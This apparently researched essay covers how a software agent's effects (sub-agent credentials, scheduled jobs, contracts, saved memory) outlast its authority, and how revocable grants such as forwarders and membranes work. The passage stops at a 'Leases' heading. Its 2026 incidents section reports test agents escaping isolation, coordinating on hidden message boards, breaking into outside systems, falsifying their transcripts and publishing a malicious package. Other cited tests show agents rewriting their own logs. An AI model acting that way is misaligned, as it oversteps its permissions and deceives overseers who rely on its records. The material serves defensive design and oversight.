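# Effects that outlast an agent's authority: delegated work, scheduled jobs and contracts

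## Authority, effects and what it means for authority to end

Delegating authority means letting someone else act in one's place. Companies delegate to employees, brokers and lawyers, and now also to software agents. These are programs, mostly built around a large language model, that work out their own steps towards a goal and carry them out by calling other programs. An agent might buy supplies, change code or book services. Whoever gives it authority normally limits how long that authority lasts, for example until Friday or until the job is done.

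The time limit stops the agent but doesn't automatically stop what the agent has started. By Friday the agent may have handed part of the job to another agent, scheduled a task or launched a program that runs by itself. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes, in its account of how to shut down AI systems under test, that all of these can continue without the agent. Stopping the agent can even start something new, if a task is set to run when the agent's regular signal goes missing. A person who grants authority therefore has to end it and also find out whether it has really ended. Computer security researchers have worked on parts of this problem since the 1960s, and the law of agency has dealt with parts of it for much longer.

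### One week of purchasing

The following case is invented but ordinary. A company lets a purchasing agent buy things from Monday 09:00 to Friday 17:00, up to a total of 10,000 euros. On Thursday the agent signs a 12-month contract for printer maintenance at 400 euros a month. It also schedules a 300-euro order of office supplies for every Monday, starting the following week, to run under a company service account (a login that belongs to a program instead of a person). On Friday at 16:50, with a few purchases unfinished, it starts a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts or instructs to do part of its work) and gives it a credential that is valid for 24 hours. A credential is whatever a program presents to get access, such as a password or a digital token.

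At 17:00 the purchasing agent's own access ends, exactly as planned. This is what remains:

| Left behind | Ends by itself | Remaining after Friday 17:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-agent's credential | Saturday 16:50 | 23 hours 50 minutes of delegated access |
| Monday order | never | 52 × 300 = 15,600 euros a year |
| Maintenance contract | after 12 months | 12 × 400 = 4,800 euros |

The Monday order alone passes the 10,000-euro cap on its 34th run (34 × 300 = 10,200). The order and the contract together cost 20,400 euros in the first year, just over twice what the company agreed to. The cost of the sub-agent's day of access can't be calculated without knowing what the credential allows it to buy.

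No single step exceeded the cap, though. An order for 300 euros is far below it, and so is the contract, even at its full value. A purchasing system that checks each transaction against the cap when it is made would approve them all.

### Principal and agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to have another, the agent, act for it under its control, and the agent consents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds the feature that matters most for lasting effects: the agent has power to affect the principal's legal relations. When an agent signs within that power, the principal has a contract. It's doubtful whether a program can consent in the sense this definition requires, so the purchasing agent may be an agent only by analogy. But the company is plainly in the principal's position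 and will get the printer invoices.

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. Authority to sign a contract therefore depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it signs, regardless of when the consequences occur. If the purchasing agent had authority when it signed on Thursday, that signature is still authorized after the agent's mandate ends on Friday.

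Computer scientists use "principal" differently. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorisations. By that definition, the purchasing agent could itself be a principal. In the legal sense, a principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. That sense is more useful here because it identifies the party that bears the consequences.

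### Permission and authority

"Authority" also needs a more precise definition. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2011), a doctoral thesis on building secure software from parts that don't trust each other, distinguishes it from permission. A program's permissions are what the access rules allow it to do directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about by using those permissions, directly or through other programs.

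Miller's example involves two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file that lists a Unix computer's user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob doesn't, but it has permission to send requests to Alice, which writes whatever Bob requests. Bob therefore has authority to change the file. This authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behavior. If Alice were changed to ignore Bob's requests, Bob would lose the authority even though the permissions stayed the same.

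The same thing happens in the purchasing case on Friday evening. If the purchasing agent is still running at 18:00 and the sub-agent still follows its instructions, the purchasing agent can keep buying through the sub-agent with no purchasing permission of its own. An administrator who looks up the purchasing agent's permissions at 18:00 will find none and may well conclude that it can no longer buy anything.

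Miller is precise about why that check fails. Write ⊆ for "is contained in". Then, for any program:

current permissions ⊆ eventual permissions ⊆ eventual authority ⊆ any safe bound on authority

Current permissions are easy to look up, and they are the smallest of the four sets. Analysts want to know eventual authority, but nobody can compute it in general, since it depends on what every program along the way will do. They have to use a bound instead, a larger set that certainly contains it. If an effect lies outside the bound, the program can't cause it. The crudest safe bound assumes that any program will pass on anything it can, and it raises many false alarms. Miller recommends a tighter bound that takes into account the known behaviour of some trusted programs and is still safe. Miller defined permission and authority only informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) proposed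 formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, using a small model programming language.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the error in *Paradigm Regained* with a proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. The list contains those with permission but misses anyone who reaches the object through an intermediary. Careful programmers use intermediaries to limit access, so the list can mislead the officer even when nobody has attacked anything or made a mistake.

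### Tickets and lists

A computer can decide whether to carry out a request in two basic ways. It can look up the requester's name in the resource's access control list, which works like a guest list. Or it can accept a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it, like a cinema ticket. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an identity-standards group's draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, associates list-based systems with the question "Who are you?" and the alternative with "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?"

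The choice affects how authority ends. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, describes a user, Doe, who shares data with another user, Smith, and then remembers that it includes something confidential. If Smith holds a capability, Doe cannot disable Smith's copy without extra machinery. Doe can only destroy the original data, which also cuts off everyone else who was sharing it. Smith may also have made more copies, and finding them would mean searching the whole system. Miller and Shapiro agree that a bare capability gives "unconditional, full, perpetual access". Their remedy is to hand out access to a forwarder that the grantor can switch off. Another remedy is a lease, which lapses unless someone renews it.

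With a list, Doe deletes Smith's name and the system refuses Smith the next time it checks the list. But the tutorial explains that checking the list at every memory access would be slow, so a practical design checks it at the first access and then loads a private capability into the processor, which serves for all later accesses. Deleting Smith's name has no effect on capabilities that running processors have already loaded. The operator can fix this by clearing the stored capabilities of all processors, which forces a fresh check at the next use. So by 1975 the literature had described the gap between ending a permission and ending its effects, at least within a single computer.

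Authority can end by expiry or revocation. A grant expires at a time or event fixed in advance, as the purchasing agent's does on Friday at 17:00. Revocation withdraws a grant before it would otherwise have ended, as when the company hears about the sub-agent at 18:00 and cancels its credential. Bucci and colleagues point out that the two work best together. A service has to keep a record of every revoked delegation in case someone presents it again, and an expiry date determines when the service can safely delete that record. Short terms limit the damage, but terms that are too short make the delegation useless for regular work.

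### From grant to effect

Both expiry and revocation act on the grant. The effect comes at the far end of a chain, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, gives the links names:

grant → issued authorisation → carrier → effect frontier → effect

A grant is a general permission to act. An issued authorisation is a decision, made under the grant, that covers one particular request or piece of work. A carrier is anything through which the granted authority can produce a later effect, such as a running process, a credential, a queued message or a timer. The effect frontier is the last point before an effect at which somebody can still prevent it.

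*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates the chain with a software release. An agent reads an approval to install a new version of a program and prepares the request. The owner withdraws the approval before the agent sends the request. The version to be installed and the target machine have not changed, so a check that compares versions finds nothing wrong. The service installs the program and reports success. The grant is gone by then, but the carrier (the prepared request) still exists, and nothing between the carrier and the frontier checks the grant again.

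A credential's effects can outlast its end date because the date matters only where some program checks it. If the last check comes before a message is queued or a timer is set, the effect can still occur after the credential expires, perhaps minutes later for a message or years later for a timer.

Each of the usual signs that something has stopped covers only one link in the chain. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a confirmed cancellation proves that a service accepted the request to cancel or tried to act on it, a process exit proves that one process is gone, and a revoked token proves that its issuer will no longer accept it. In the paper's counterexample, a controller has all three confirmations while a message sits in a remote queue, and a worker can still turn it into a real transaction.

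Locating the frontier takes some care because it can lie well before anyone sees a result, and in a system spread over several machines it may not be a single moment. Undoing an effect later doesn't move the frontier. A refund, for example, is a second event, and the unwanted purchase still happened.

In the purchasing case, the three leftovers are at different points in the chain. The sub-agent's credential is a carrier that can produce further authorisations, each of which would still have to reach its own frontier. Each Monday order reaches its frontier when the supplier accepts it, and the company can cancel the order until then.

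Santos-Grueiro, however, requires evidence linking a carrier to the authorisation it carries, so it isn't enough that the agent caused the Monday order. The order runs under a service account with its own purchasing rights, and if nobody recorded that the agent set up the schedule, a search that starts from the agent's grant won't find it. In Miller's terms, the order was within the agent's authority all along because the agent could bring it about, even though the record of permissions doesn't show this.

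The company took on the contract's obligation on Thursday and has therefore passed that frontier. Santos-Grueiro treats a later event that matters to the principal's policy as a separate effect with its own frontier, so the twelve monthly payments would give the company twelve more chances to step in. Zhu and Wang count settlement as part of the earlier commitment. For a contract, their reading seems closer to the truth, because the company can withhold the 400 euros due in March but will still owe them.

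### Three things that "ended" can mean

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three states that people tend to treat as one when they say that authority has ended. A household account at a grocer's illustrates the differences.

A housekeeper orders food on the household's account. On Thursday the housekeeper orders bread, which the household wants, and a case of champagne, which it doesn't, both for delivery on Saturday. On Friday the household tells the grocer to accept no more orders from the housekeeper, and the grocer complies. This is future-use closure, which means that the ended grant can't produce any new authorisation. It doesn't cancel Thursday's orders, so the champagne is still due on Saturday.

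If the household also gets the champagne taken off the van, it has effect closure, which means that no authorisation already issued can still lead to an effect that the principal's policy rejects. The bread will still arrive on Saturday, but the household doesn't object to that. Once the bread has been delivered and the van holds nothing else that the housekeeper ordered, the household has reached quiescence, which means that no work that relied on the ended grant can still produce any effect.

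Only one of these states guarantees another. Quiescence implies effect closure, because if nothing can happen then nothing unwanted can happen. The other inferences fail:

- Future-use closure doesn't give effect closure. The grocer takes no new orders, and the champagne comes anyway.
- Effect closure doesn't give future-use closure. Someone unloads the champagne, and the housekeeper phones in another case.
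- Effect closure doesn't give quiescence, since the bread is still on its way.

Santos-Grueiro argues that authorisation has ended only when future-use closure and effect closure both hold for everything the grant ever authorised. Understandably, quiescence isn't required, since a company that insisted on it would have to stop deliveries it wants, or wait for them. But effect closure depends on a policy, so somebody must have decided, for example, that bread deliveries may continue and champagne deliveries may not. A principal who has never said which remaining effects are acceptable can't establish effect closure in any useful sense. If the policy is that nothing more may happen under the old grant, effect closure is equivalent to quiescence.

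Zhu and Wang define quiescence relative to one grant, so a system can be quiescent for that grant while it does other work. The grocer's van, for example, may be out all day with other customers' shopping. Similarly, a worker program that serves two departments can keep running for one after the other's grant has ended, provided that its continuing work rests on the grant that is still valid. Conversely, a system in which every process is idle may not be quiescent, because it may still contain a timer set for Monday.

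The purchasing agent's authority hasn't ended at 17:00 on Friday in any of the three senses. Future-use closure fails because the sub-agent's credential comes from the ended grant and can support new purchases until Saturday at 16:50, or longer if the sub-agent has been able to pass on its access. The Monday order violates effect closure only if the company doesn't want 300 euros of office supplies a week. The company may want them for a month but not for a year, in which case the order becomes a problem only later. Quiescence is impossible while the order has no end date.

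### No bad intent required

Even a perfectly obedient agent will leave effects that outlast its authority, simply by doing its job with the tools it has. The effects in this example can all have ordinary explanations. Twenty-four hours may be the standard lifetime of the company's credentials. People run scheduled jobs under service accounts so that the jobs don't break when an employee leaves, and annual maintenance contracts are often cheaper than monthly ones. An agent that wanted its influence to last could use the same methods.

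Santos-Grueiro tested GitHub, Kafka and NATS and found services that behaved exactly as documented but still left authorised work able to cause unwanted effects. He chose the cases to cover different mechanisms, so they don't show how common the problem is. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that, in released agent frameworks, an effect can occur after the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout. The tests used no AI model, so no intentions were involved.

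Much of the trouble starts earlier, with how much access agents get and how long they keep it. Coding agents often receive broad access for a whole task when they need a given file for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared two systems that granted the same extra access at the same moments. One withdrew it when the step was over, and the other never did. The system with withdrawal rejected all ten later attempts to use the old access. The other allowed all ten, although the good reason for granting the access no longer applied. The experiment staged those attempts, so the result shows what remains possible but gives little indication of how often an agent would try.

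## Listing what an agent can leave behind and deciding what may continue

A company can only withdraw access it knows about, and on Friday evening the purchasing company would still have to discover the Monday order and the sub-agent's credential. The first job, before the agent starts, is therefore to list everything it could set going that might still have effects after the grant ends.

On Monday at 08:55 the agent hasn't done anything yet, so the company can list only the places where leftovers could arise, such as the computer the agent runs on, the service that issues its credentials, the scheduler and the suppliers' ordering systems. Zhu and Wang start their shutdown procedure from a list like this, covering every system that work under the grant can reach and every channel between those systems. Individual carriers can appear later, provided that each one appears in a listed system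 or channel. If a system offers no way to find or block carriers, it stays on the list and its state counts as unknown.

The company should build the list from what the agent can do, since its task description is a poor guide. A purchasing agent with a login on a computer can probably start background programs and write files that its next session will read, though a description of its purchasing work is unlikely to mention either. A practical method is to take each of the agent's tools and ask what could still happen at 17:01 on Friday, or next March, if the agent used it at 16:59.

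A coding agent can leave a lot behind. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems on 116 operating-system mechanisms. Much like an operating system, the agents start processes, keep files, use the network, run scheduled jobs and save state between sessions. But 65 of the mechanisms had no counterpart in the agents, and most of those 65 were protections.

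### Ten kinds of carrier

Zhu and Wang name the first seven kinds of effect in the table below. Saved memory, published files and contracts matter as much to a principal.

| Carrier | What keeps it alive | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child process (a program the agent starts) | the operating system, until the program exits | the machine's administrator | the administrator |
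| Delegated credential | its validity period and any renewals | the issuer, though not every holder | the issuer |
| Queued message | the queue's storage, until a worker program takes it | the queue's operator | the operator, or the worker's owner |
| Retry (a failed request that a program will repeat) | the program's retry rule | the program's owner | the program's owner |
| Timer or scheduled job | the scheduler | the scheduler's administrator | the administrator, or the job's owner |
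| Webhook (a standing request for a message whenever some event happens) | a registration at the service that sends the messages | the account holder at that service | the account holder, or the receiver by refusing the messages |
| Reservation | the provider's hold, until it lapses or becomes a purchase | the provider and the customer | the customer, sometimes for a fee |
| Saved memory and instructions | whatever loads them into later sessions | anyone who can read the files | whoever controls what later sessions load |
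| Published file | the host, and everyone with a copy | the public, though nobody sees all the copies | the host, for its own copy |
| Contract | the obligation itself | the parties | the parties, as the terms allow |

In many of these rows, the person who can stop the carrier may work for someone other than the company. If an outside firm runs the queue, issues the credential or hosts the file, the company can only ask that firm to stop the carrier.

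When a parent process exits on a Unix system, the system assigns any child process still running to another parent and lets it continue. Li and colleagues tested how well three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, could stop their own background tasks. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from the agent's list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task properly. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and the identifiers it listed belonged to a wrapper program around the real process. Each result was the same in all five runs, on one version of each product. Anyone checking for leftover processes should therefore use the machine's process list rather than the agent's.

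A leftover process can also keep an agent running after it has finished its work. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two agents on a high-performance computing system that kept running for 941 and 1,461 seconds after replying, because a command they had started was waiting for input that never came. The developers changed the system so that each run ends its own background commands when it finishes. In the final test, every agent exited within a second of its last reply. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) analyses more than 40,000 issue reports about six agent frameworks and lists lingering "zombie" processes among the causes of unresponsive systems.

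The process may have credentials as well. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that runs every agent as an ordinary Unix-style process. A child process receives its own assignment but inherits its parent's environment variables, where programs commonly store passwords and keys. Li and colleagues found that, under all three coding agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. So many more programs may have a credential than appear on the issuer's list of recipients. Before the issuer revokes the credential, the agent may also have used it to obtain a second one, which needs its own entry in the inventory.

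Messages are hardest to find while they are in transit. In an example from Zhu and Wang, one service reports that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and a second service reports that its incoming queue is empty just before it accepts the message. Both reports are true, but neither includes the message. Checking each service in turn can't rule this out, so somebody has to record each message when it leaves and match it with a receipt.

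Pending retries are easy to overlook because the log may show only the failed attempt. If the purchasing agent submits an order at 16:58 while the supplier's website is down, the log shows a failed order, but the ordering program may try again at 17:10 and succeed.

An administrator who reads the schedule can see when a timer will next act. A timer can also survive a restart. In Li and colleagues' tests of Claude Code, a resumed session kept a scheduled task but not its permission settings. The task didn't fire under the test conditions, but the researchers recommend that a resumed session ask again before restoring any schedule.

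A webhook waits for an event and may do nothing for months. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a supplier's system to notify the company's ordering program whenever toner falls below a certain price, and the ordering program buys on each notice. The webhook doesn't appear in the company's scheduler because it is registered in the supplier's system, under whatever account the agent used. Reservations are less troublesome because most lapse, but until one does, a program with the booking reference may be able to turn it into a purchase.

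Saved notes have an effect only when a later session reads them, but coding agents read them automatically. In all three products that Li and colleagues tested, text that an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the next session. A note in the user's general memory file reached every project. Deleting the file still left the note's text in the session transcript.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store an item from permission for that item to influence a later decision, which it calls activation authority. The distinction is useful for an inventory because the company may want to keep the purchasing agent's note that a certain supplier delivers late, but may not want next month's agent to obey a note that reads "always buy from the other one".

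The company may be unable to fully withdraw a published file or end a contract. Taking a file down doesn't remove copies that other people have made. A contract binds the company even if all its computers are switched off, and whether the company can leave early depends on the terms and on contract law.

### Recording each carrier when it begins

Besides the list of places, the inventory needs a record of what the agent actually creates there. Each carrier should be recorded when it begins, because the link between a carrier and its grant may be visible only then, as with the Monday order under its service account.

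A useful entry for the order would briefly state its content (office supplies, 300 euros every Monday, no end date), its origin (the purchasing agent, under this week's grant), the account the job runs under and the person who can cancel it. Zhu and Wang also want each entry to identify the carrier's parent, so an administrator can trace the sub-agent's credential back to the agent that asked for it. If part of this history is missing, they treat the carrier as unknown.

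Ideally, a program writes the entry before it creates the carrier. If it creates a job and crashes before recording it, the company has a job that nobody knows about. If it records the job first, a crash can leave an entry without a job, and the worst result is that somebody looks for a job that doesn't exist. Databases have long used this method, called write-ahead logging. Li and colleagues want agents to have a similar log that records each step before it runs and can undo the reversible ones.

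The agent must not be able to edit the record. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when running with permission checks switched off. Gemini CLI could not, but only because a filter blocked the kind of command used in the test. When a session resumed, all three products loaded a forged transcript entry as if the user had written it, in all eight runs of each product. An agent could also damage such a record just by tidying up its working folder. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a log of every tool call outside the agent, where entries can be added but not changed.

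### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, each on its own task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces their communication back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software server, asking other agents for a file it lacked. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents were finding such notes from the next day, and over time the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began with a note that one agent had left as external memory.

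On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The replacement server started empty, which erased the board. OpenAI describes this as a side effect, because the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board on the new server, so erasing the old notes had removed one set of carriers without stopping the agents from making more. OpenAI also points out that the model behind most of the agents was in training while the first board existed. The model may have learned the habit during that training, which would make it a carrier too, but OpenAI hasn't established that.

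Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated events up to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main new board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About ten hours after that board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running.

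Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply, but some agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

In the same investigation, agents could edit the logs inside their own containers (the isolated environments in which they ran), and some tried to, but the real record was kept elsewhere, which protected it from deletion. Even so, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents falsified some entries, so that the transcript showed a command or result other than the real one. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. A record kept in a safe place can still be false if its contents pass through the agent first. The scheduler should therefore write the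 entry for a scheduled job, and the credential service should write the entry for a credential.

A full transcript also does not work well as an inventory. The investigators spent six days and about $400,000 worth of AI usage on the material, and had to rely on AI models that made mistakes for much of the reading. A company that wants to know at 17:00 on Friday what is still running needs a list that a person can read in a few minutes.

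Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the second incident. During a hacking test, the model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it.

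In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The model's session timed out while it was preparing another package. Anthropic doesn't report any installation after the session ended, so the incident doesn't show an effect outlasting its agent. It does show how little an operator may be able to do about a published file, because Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old transcripts in late July, after PyPI had already removed the package. One of the 15 systems had also leaked a credential, which the model used to get into a security company's database, and removing the package didn't revoke that credential.

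An inventory based on the operators' intentions would have missed both leftovers, because OpenAI had given its agents access to the server to install software and Anthropic believed its test was offline. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem.

### Stop, finish, hand over or repair

Once the company has a list, it has to decide what to do about each item. Stopping everything is simple but often wrong. In most cases, the company can decide by asking whether anyone can still prevent the effect and whether the principal wants it.

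A carrier must stop if its effect is unwanted and somebody can still prevent that effect. Any carrier that can produce new authorisations under the grant that has ended must also stop, even if nobody objects to what it has done so far.

Work may finish if the principal accepts the result and the work will end by itself, like a file transfer with ten minutes to go. The decision also depends on how far the work has got. Zhu and Wang note that a company can often discard a task that is still a proposal. But an accepted task may already have entries in a queue, a running one may have passed on credentials, and a nearly complete one may take effect before a cancellation arrives. Permission to finish should therefore include a limit on what the work may still do and a time when somebody will check that it has ended.

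Other things have to continue and need someone to look after them, so they should pass to a new owner. Backups must keep running after the agent that set them up has gone. Someone has to receive a delivery that is already under way, check it and deal with the invoice. A lease on premises comes with rent to pay and a renewal date to remember.

Zhu and Wang call such a transfer "rebinding" and set strict conditions for it. The work must have enough authority without the ended grant, the system must make a fresh authorisation decision, and the work must stay exactly the same. Anything the work has started needs its own transfer, unless the first one explicitly covers it. Changing the name in a job's "owner" field isn't enough if the job still relies on the old grant.

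Handing work over can become a way to avoid deciding whether it should continue. An office manager who receives six scheduled jobs on a Friday afternoon may well accept them all without looking. Giving each job a new end date limits how long an unneeded one can run. If nobody accepts a job, stopping it is a sensible default for a supply order but a terrible one for backups, so the company should decide who will take over anything essential before the agent starts.

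Some effects have already happened and can't be reversed, so the company can only repair the harm. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a severe case from the Netherlands. From 2013 to 2019, the tax administration used a risk-scoring program to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the administration had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of which had to pay back tens of thousands of euros. Withdrawing the program didn't return the money, and in 2021, according to government reports, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

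The Dutch program scored claims and was far simpler than today's agents, but the same problem arises when an agent wrongly cancels a customer's order or sends a false accusation. Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawn systems that includes preserving the record of decisions, remedying the harm, giving people a way to contest what happened and naming someone who remains accountable. Frimpong also warns that a system's classifications can stay in an organisation's records and distort later decisions. This is plausible but poorly documented. For example, Frimpong found no independently verified account of what happened inside Amazon after it abandoned a hiring tool.

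There is also little evidence on repairing an agent's saved memory. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little work on correcting what an agent had derived from a bad entry, or on checking whether the correction lasts once the agent starts learning again. A repair has to cover every place where the bad influence could return, while an attacker needs only one path that works.

The company won't be able to classify everything, because it won't always find out what state a carrier is in. Zhu and Wang mark these items as unknown, and a timeout or an agent's assurance that it has stopped isn't enough to change that.

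### Sorting the purchasing agent's leftovers

Besides the sub-agent's credential, the Monday order and the maintenance contract, a normal week of purchasing leaves goods on the way and notes in the agent's memory, and the sub-agent still has a few unfinished purchases. The company might sort them like this:

| Leftover | Decision | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-agent and its credential | stop | ends the process and has the credential revoked |
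| Purchases that a supplier has accepted | finish | lets them go through, within the 10,000-euro cap |
| Purchases that no supplier has accepted | stop | cancels them; an employee can place them again |
| Goods on the way | hand over | asks the office manager to receive and check them |
| Monday order | hand over | has the office manager authorise it afresh for four weeks |
| Notes about suppliers | hand over | keeps the facts and removes the instructions |
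| Maintenance contract | hand over, or repair | gives it to the facilities manager, or negotiates a way out |

The Monday order can now cost at most 4 × 300 = 1,200 euros before somebody has to review it again. The new authorisation must replace the old job, or the company will get two deliveries every Monday.

The decision about the contract depends on whether the company wants the printers maintained. If it does, the facilities manager takes over the visits, the invoices and the date for giving notice. If it doesn't, the company can try to negotiate an exit, and if that fails it may have to pay for all twelve months.

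The company could have predicted much of this on Monday morning. Its credentials last 24 hours, so any credential issued after 17:00 on Thursday will outlast the grant unless somebody revokes it. The scheduler accepts jobs with no end date, and the agent can sign a 12-month contract during a five-day grant. These facts belong in the inventory before the agent buys anything, while the company can still change what it is about to grant.

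## Granting authority that can be withdrawn

When the company gives the purchasing agent access to the ordering system on Monday at 08:55, it needs a grant that it can end without the agent's help or a search for copied credentials. A password would be the easiest thing to give, but the company couldn't reliably take it back on Friday, because a program can copy a password any number of times and the company might not find every copy.

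### An old objection to capabilities

Many researchers used to believe that authority granted through capabilities couldn't be withdrawn, because even the creator of a resource can't take back a capability that another program holds. In a 2001 comparison of access control systems, Chander, Dean and Mitchell called delegation with capabilities "trivial" and revocation "infeasible".

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, accept the premise and reject the conclusion. Nobody can revoke the capability itself, but the grantor can arrange things so that the capability stops being useful. In the purchasing case it works like this:

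1. The company holds a capability for the ordering system. It creates a forwarder, which passes on messages, and a switch that controls the forwarder.
2. It gives the agent a capability for the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. The agent sends its orders to the forwarder, which passes them through the switch to the ordering system. For the agent, this is just like using the ordering system.
4. On Friday at 17:00 the company tells the switch to stop, and the switch drops its reference to the ordering system.
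5. The agent still has the forwarder, but its orders no longer go anywhere.

Miller and Shapiro's program for this is only a few lines long. The forwarder and the switch share a variable that names the target, and the switch can set that variable to nothing.

The agent can't keep its access by making copies, because it never had a direct reference to the ordering system to copy. If it gave the forwarder to the sub-agent at 16:50, the sub-agent's access also ends at 17:00. An administrator who looks up the agent's permissions at 17:01 will see that it may still call the forwarder, but the agent no longer has the authority to buy through it. This is the reverse of the earlier Friday evening, when the agent had lost its permission but could still buy through the sub-agent.

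The forwarder works because a capability can give access to another program with capabilities of its own. Comparing capabilities to tickets or keys makes the objection seem stronger than it is. Miller and colleagues point out that the objection would be correct if a capability were a key, because anyone could copy the key and it would always open the same door.

Many of the credentials that agents use today are more like keys, because they are strings of text that any program can copy if it can read them. To get the effect of a forwarder, the company has to keep the real credential in a separate service and let the agent send its requests there. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two such designs. MiniScope handles an agent's requests during a session without showing it any reusable credential. In SUDP, a custodian holds the credential and carries out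 only the operation that the user approved.

Jerry Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list that the 2003 reply "cheats a bit" by meeting each objection with an extension of the capability model (see Frantz 2015, which answers his message). This criticism seems unfair for objects that communicate by messages, because a forwarder is an ordinary program and needs no extension, but it is more reasonable for direct access to computer memory.

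### Redell's cheaper forwarder

Miller and colleagues trace the forwarder to Redell's doctoral thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), though Redell was less impressed with it than they are. Redell describes a "caretaker" program that stands between an object and its users as a standard "escape hatch", but criticizes its drawbacks. If the object is a piece of memory, calling the caretaker is likely to take far longer than reading the memory. The user also has to make a different kind of request, because the request now goes to a program.

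Redell considered searching the recipient's memory for copies and weakening each one. But the copies become "moving targets" if the recipient keeps running during the search, and some may already have gone to other programs. A non-copyable capability would avoid the search, but the recipient couldn't pass it to another program even for a legitimate reason.

Redell's design replaces the caretaker program with a link, a tiny piece of memory. The grantor creates the link and makes a special "indirect" capability that points to it. The grantor then copies its own capability into the link, reduces the rights there to what the recipient needs, and hands out the indirect capability. Whenever a program uses the indirect capability, the operating system follows the link to the object. The grantor can reduce the rights in the link again at any time, and the change affects every copy of the indirect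 capability at once.

On an unmodified system this would fail, because the recipient could read the real capability out of the link and keep it. Redell had to change the operating system so that it would follow an indirect capability without revealing the real one behind it. This is the extra machinery Leichter had in mind, or something very like it.

The grantor also has to decide at the start which grants it may later want to end. Redell advised making a grant revocable whenever there is any doubt about the recipient, since any trust short of complete trust may change. This is an easy choice for the purchasing company, because passing an order through one more program adds very little to the time a language model needs to decide on it.

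### What a switch leaves untouched

Redell compared two ways of giving a program limited access. The grantor can remove some rights from a capability before passing on a copy, or pass on the copy first and revoke those rights later. The recipient ends up with the same rights either way, but in the second case it may already have used the extra ones, and revocation can't undo what it did with them, such as placing an order with a supplier.

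The agent also keeps whatever it has read. If it read a supplier's confidential price list on Wednesday, it can still use those prices on Saturday. Zhou and Zhang likewise point out that results an agent has stored can outlast its access to their source.

A simple forwarder also works only if the object behind it never gives users direct access to itself, as Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote. The same problem arises with any other object returned through the forwarder. Suppose the agent asks the ordering system for a supplier's order form and receives a direct reference to it. When the company switches off the forwarder at 17:00, the agent loses access to the ordering system but can still fill in the form.

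The remedy is a membrane, which Miller's thesis describes. It starts as a single forwarder. Whenever a reference to another object passes through, the membrane replaces that reference with a new forwarder connected to the same switch. The agent gets a forwarder for the order form, then one for anything it obtains through it, and so on. At 17:00 one switch turns them all off, so the company doesn't need a list of them.

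A membrane wraps references in both directions. If the agent gives the ordering system a reference to one of its functions, so that the system can call it when goods arrive, the system receives a forwarder that stops working at 17:00. The membrane also has to keep a record of which objects it has already wrapped. Otherwise, if the agent tried to cancel that function, the ordering system couldn't match it to the one it had registered. The Firefox browser uses membranes to separate the scripts of different websites from each other and from the browser's own code.

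But a membrane usually lets ordinary data, including passwords, through unwrapped. If the supplier's system returns the text of an access key, the agent can copy it, and the key will still work after the switch is off. A membrane also has to be the only route between the two sides, so a shared folder where either side can leave references or passwords would defeat it.

### Leases

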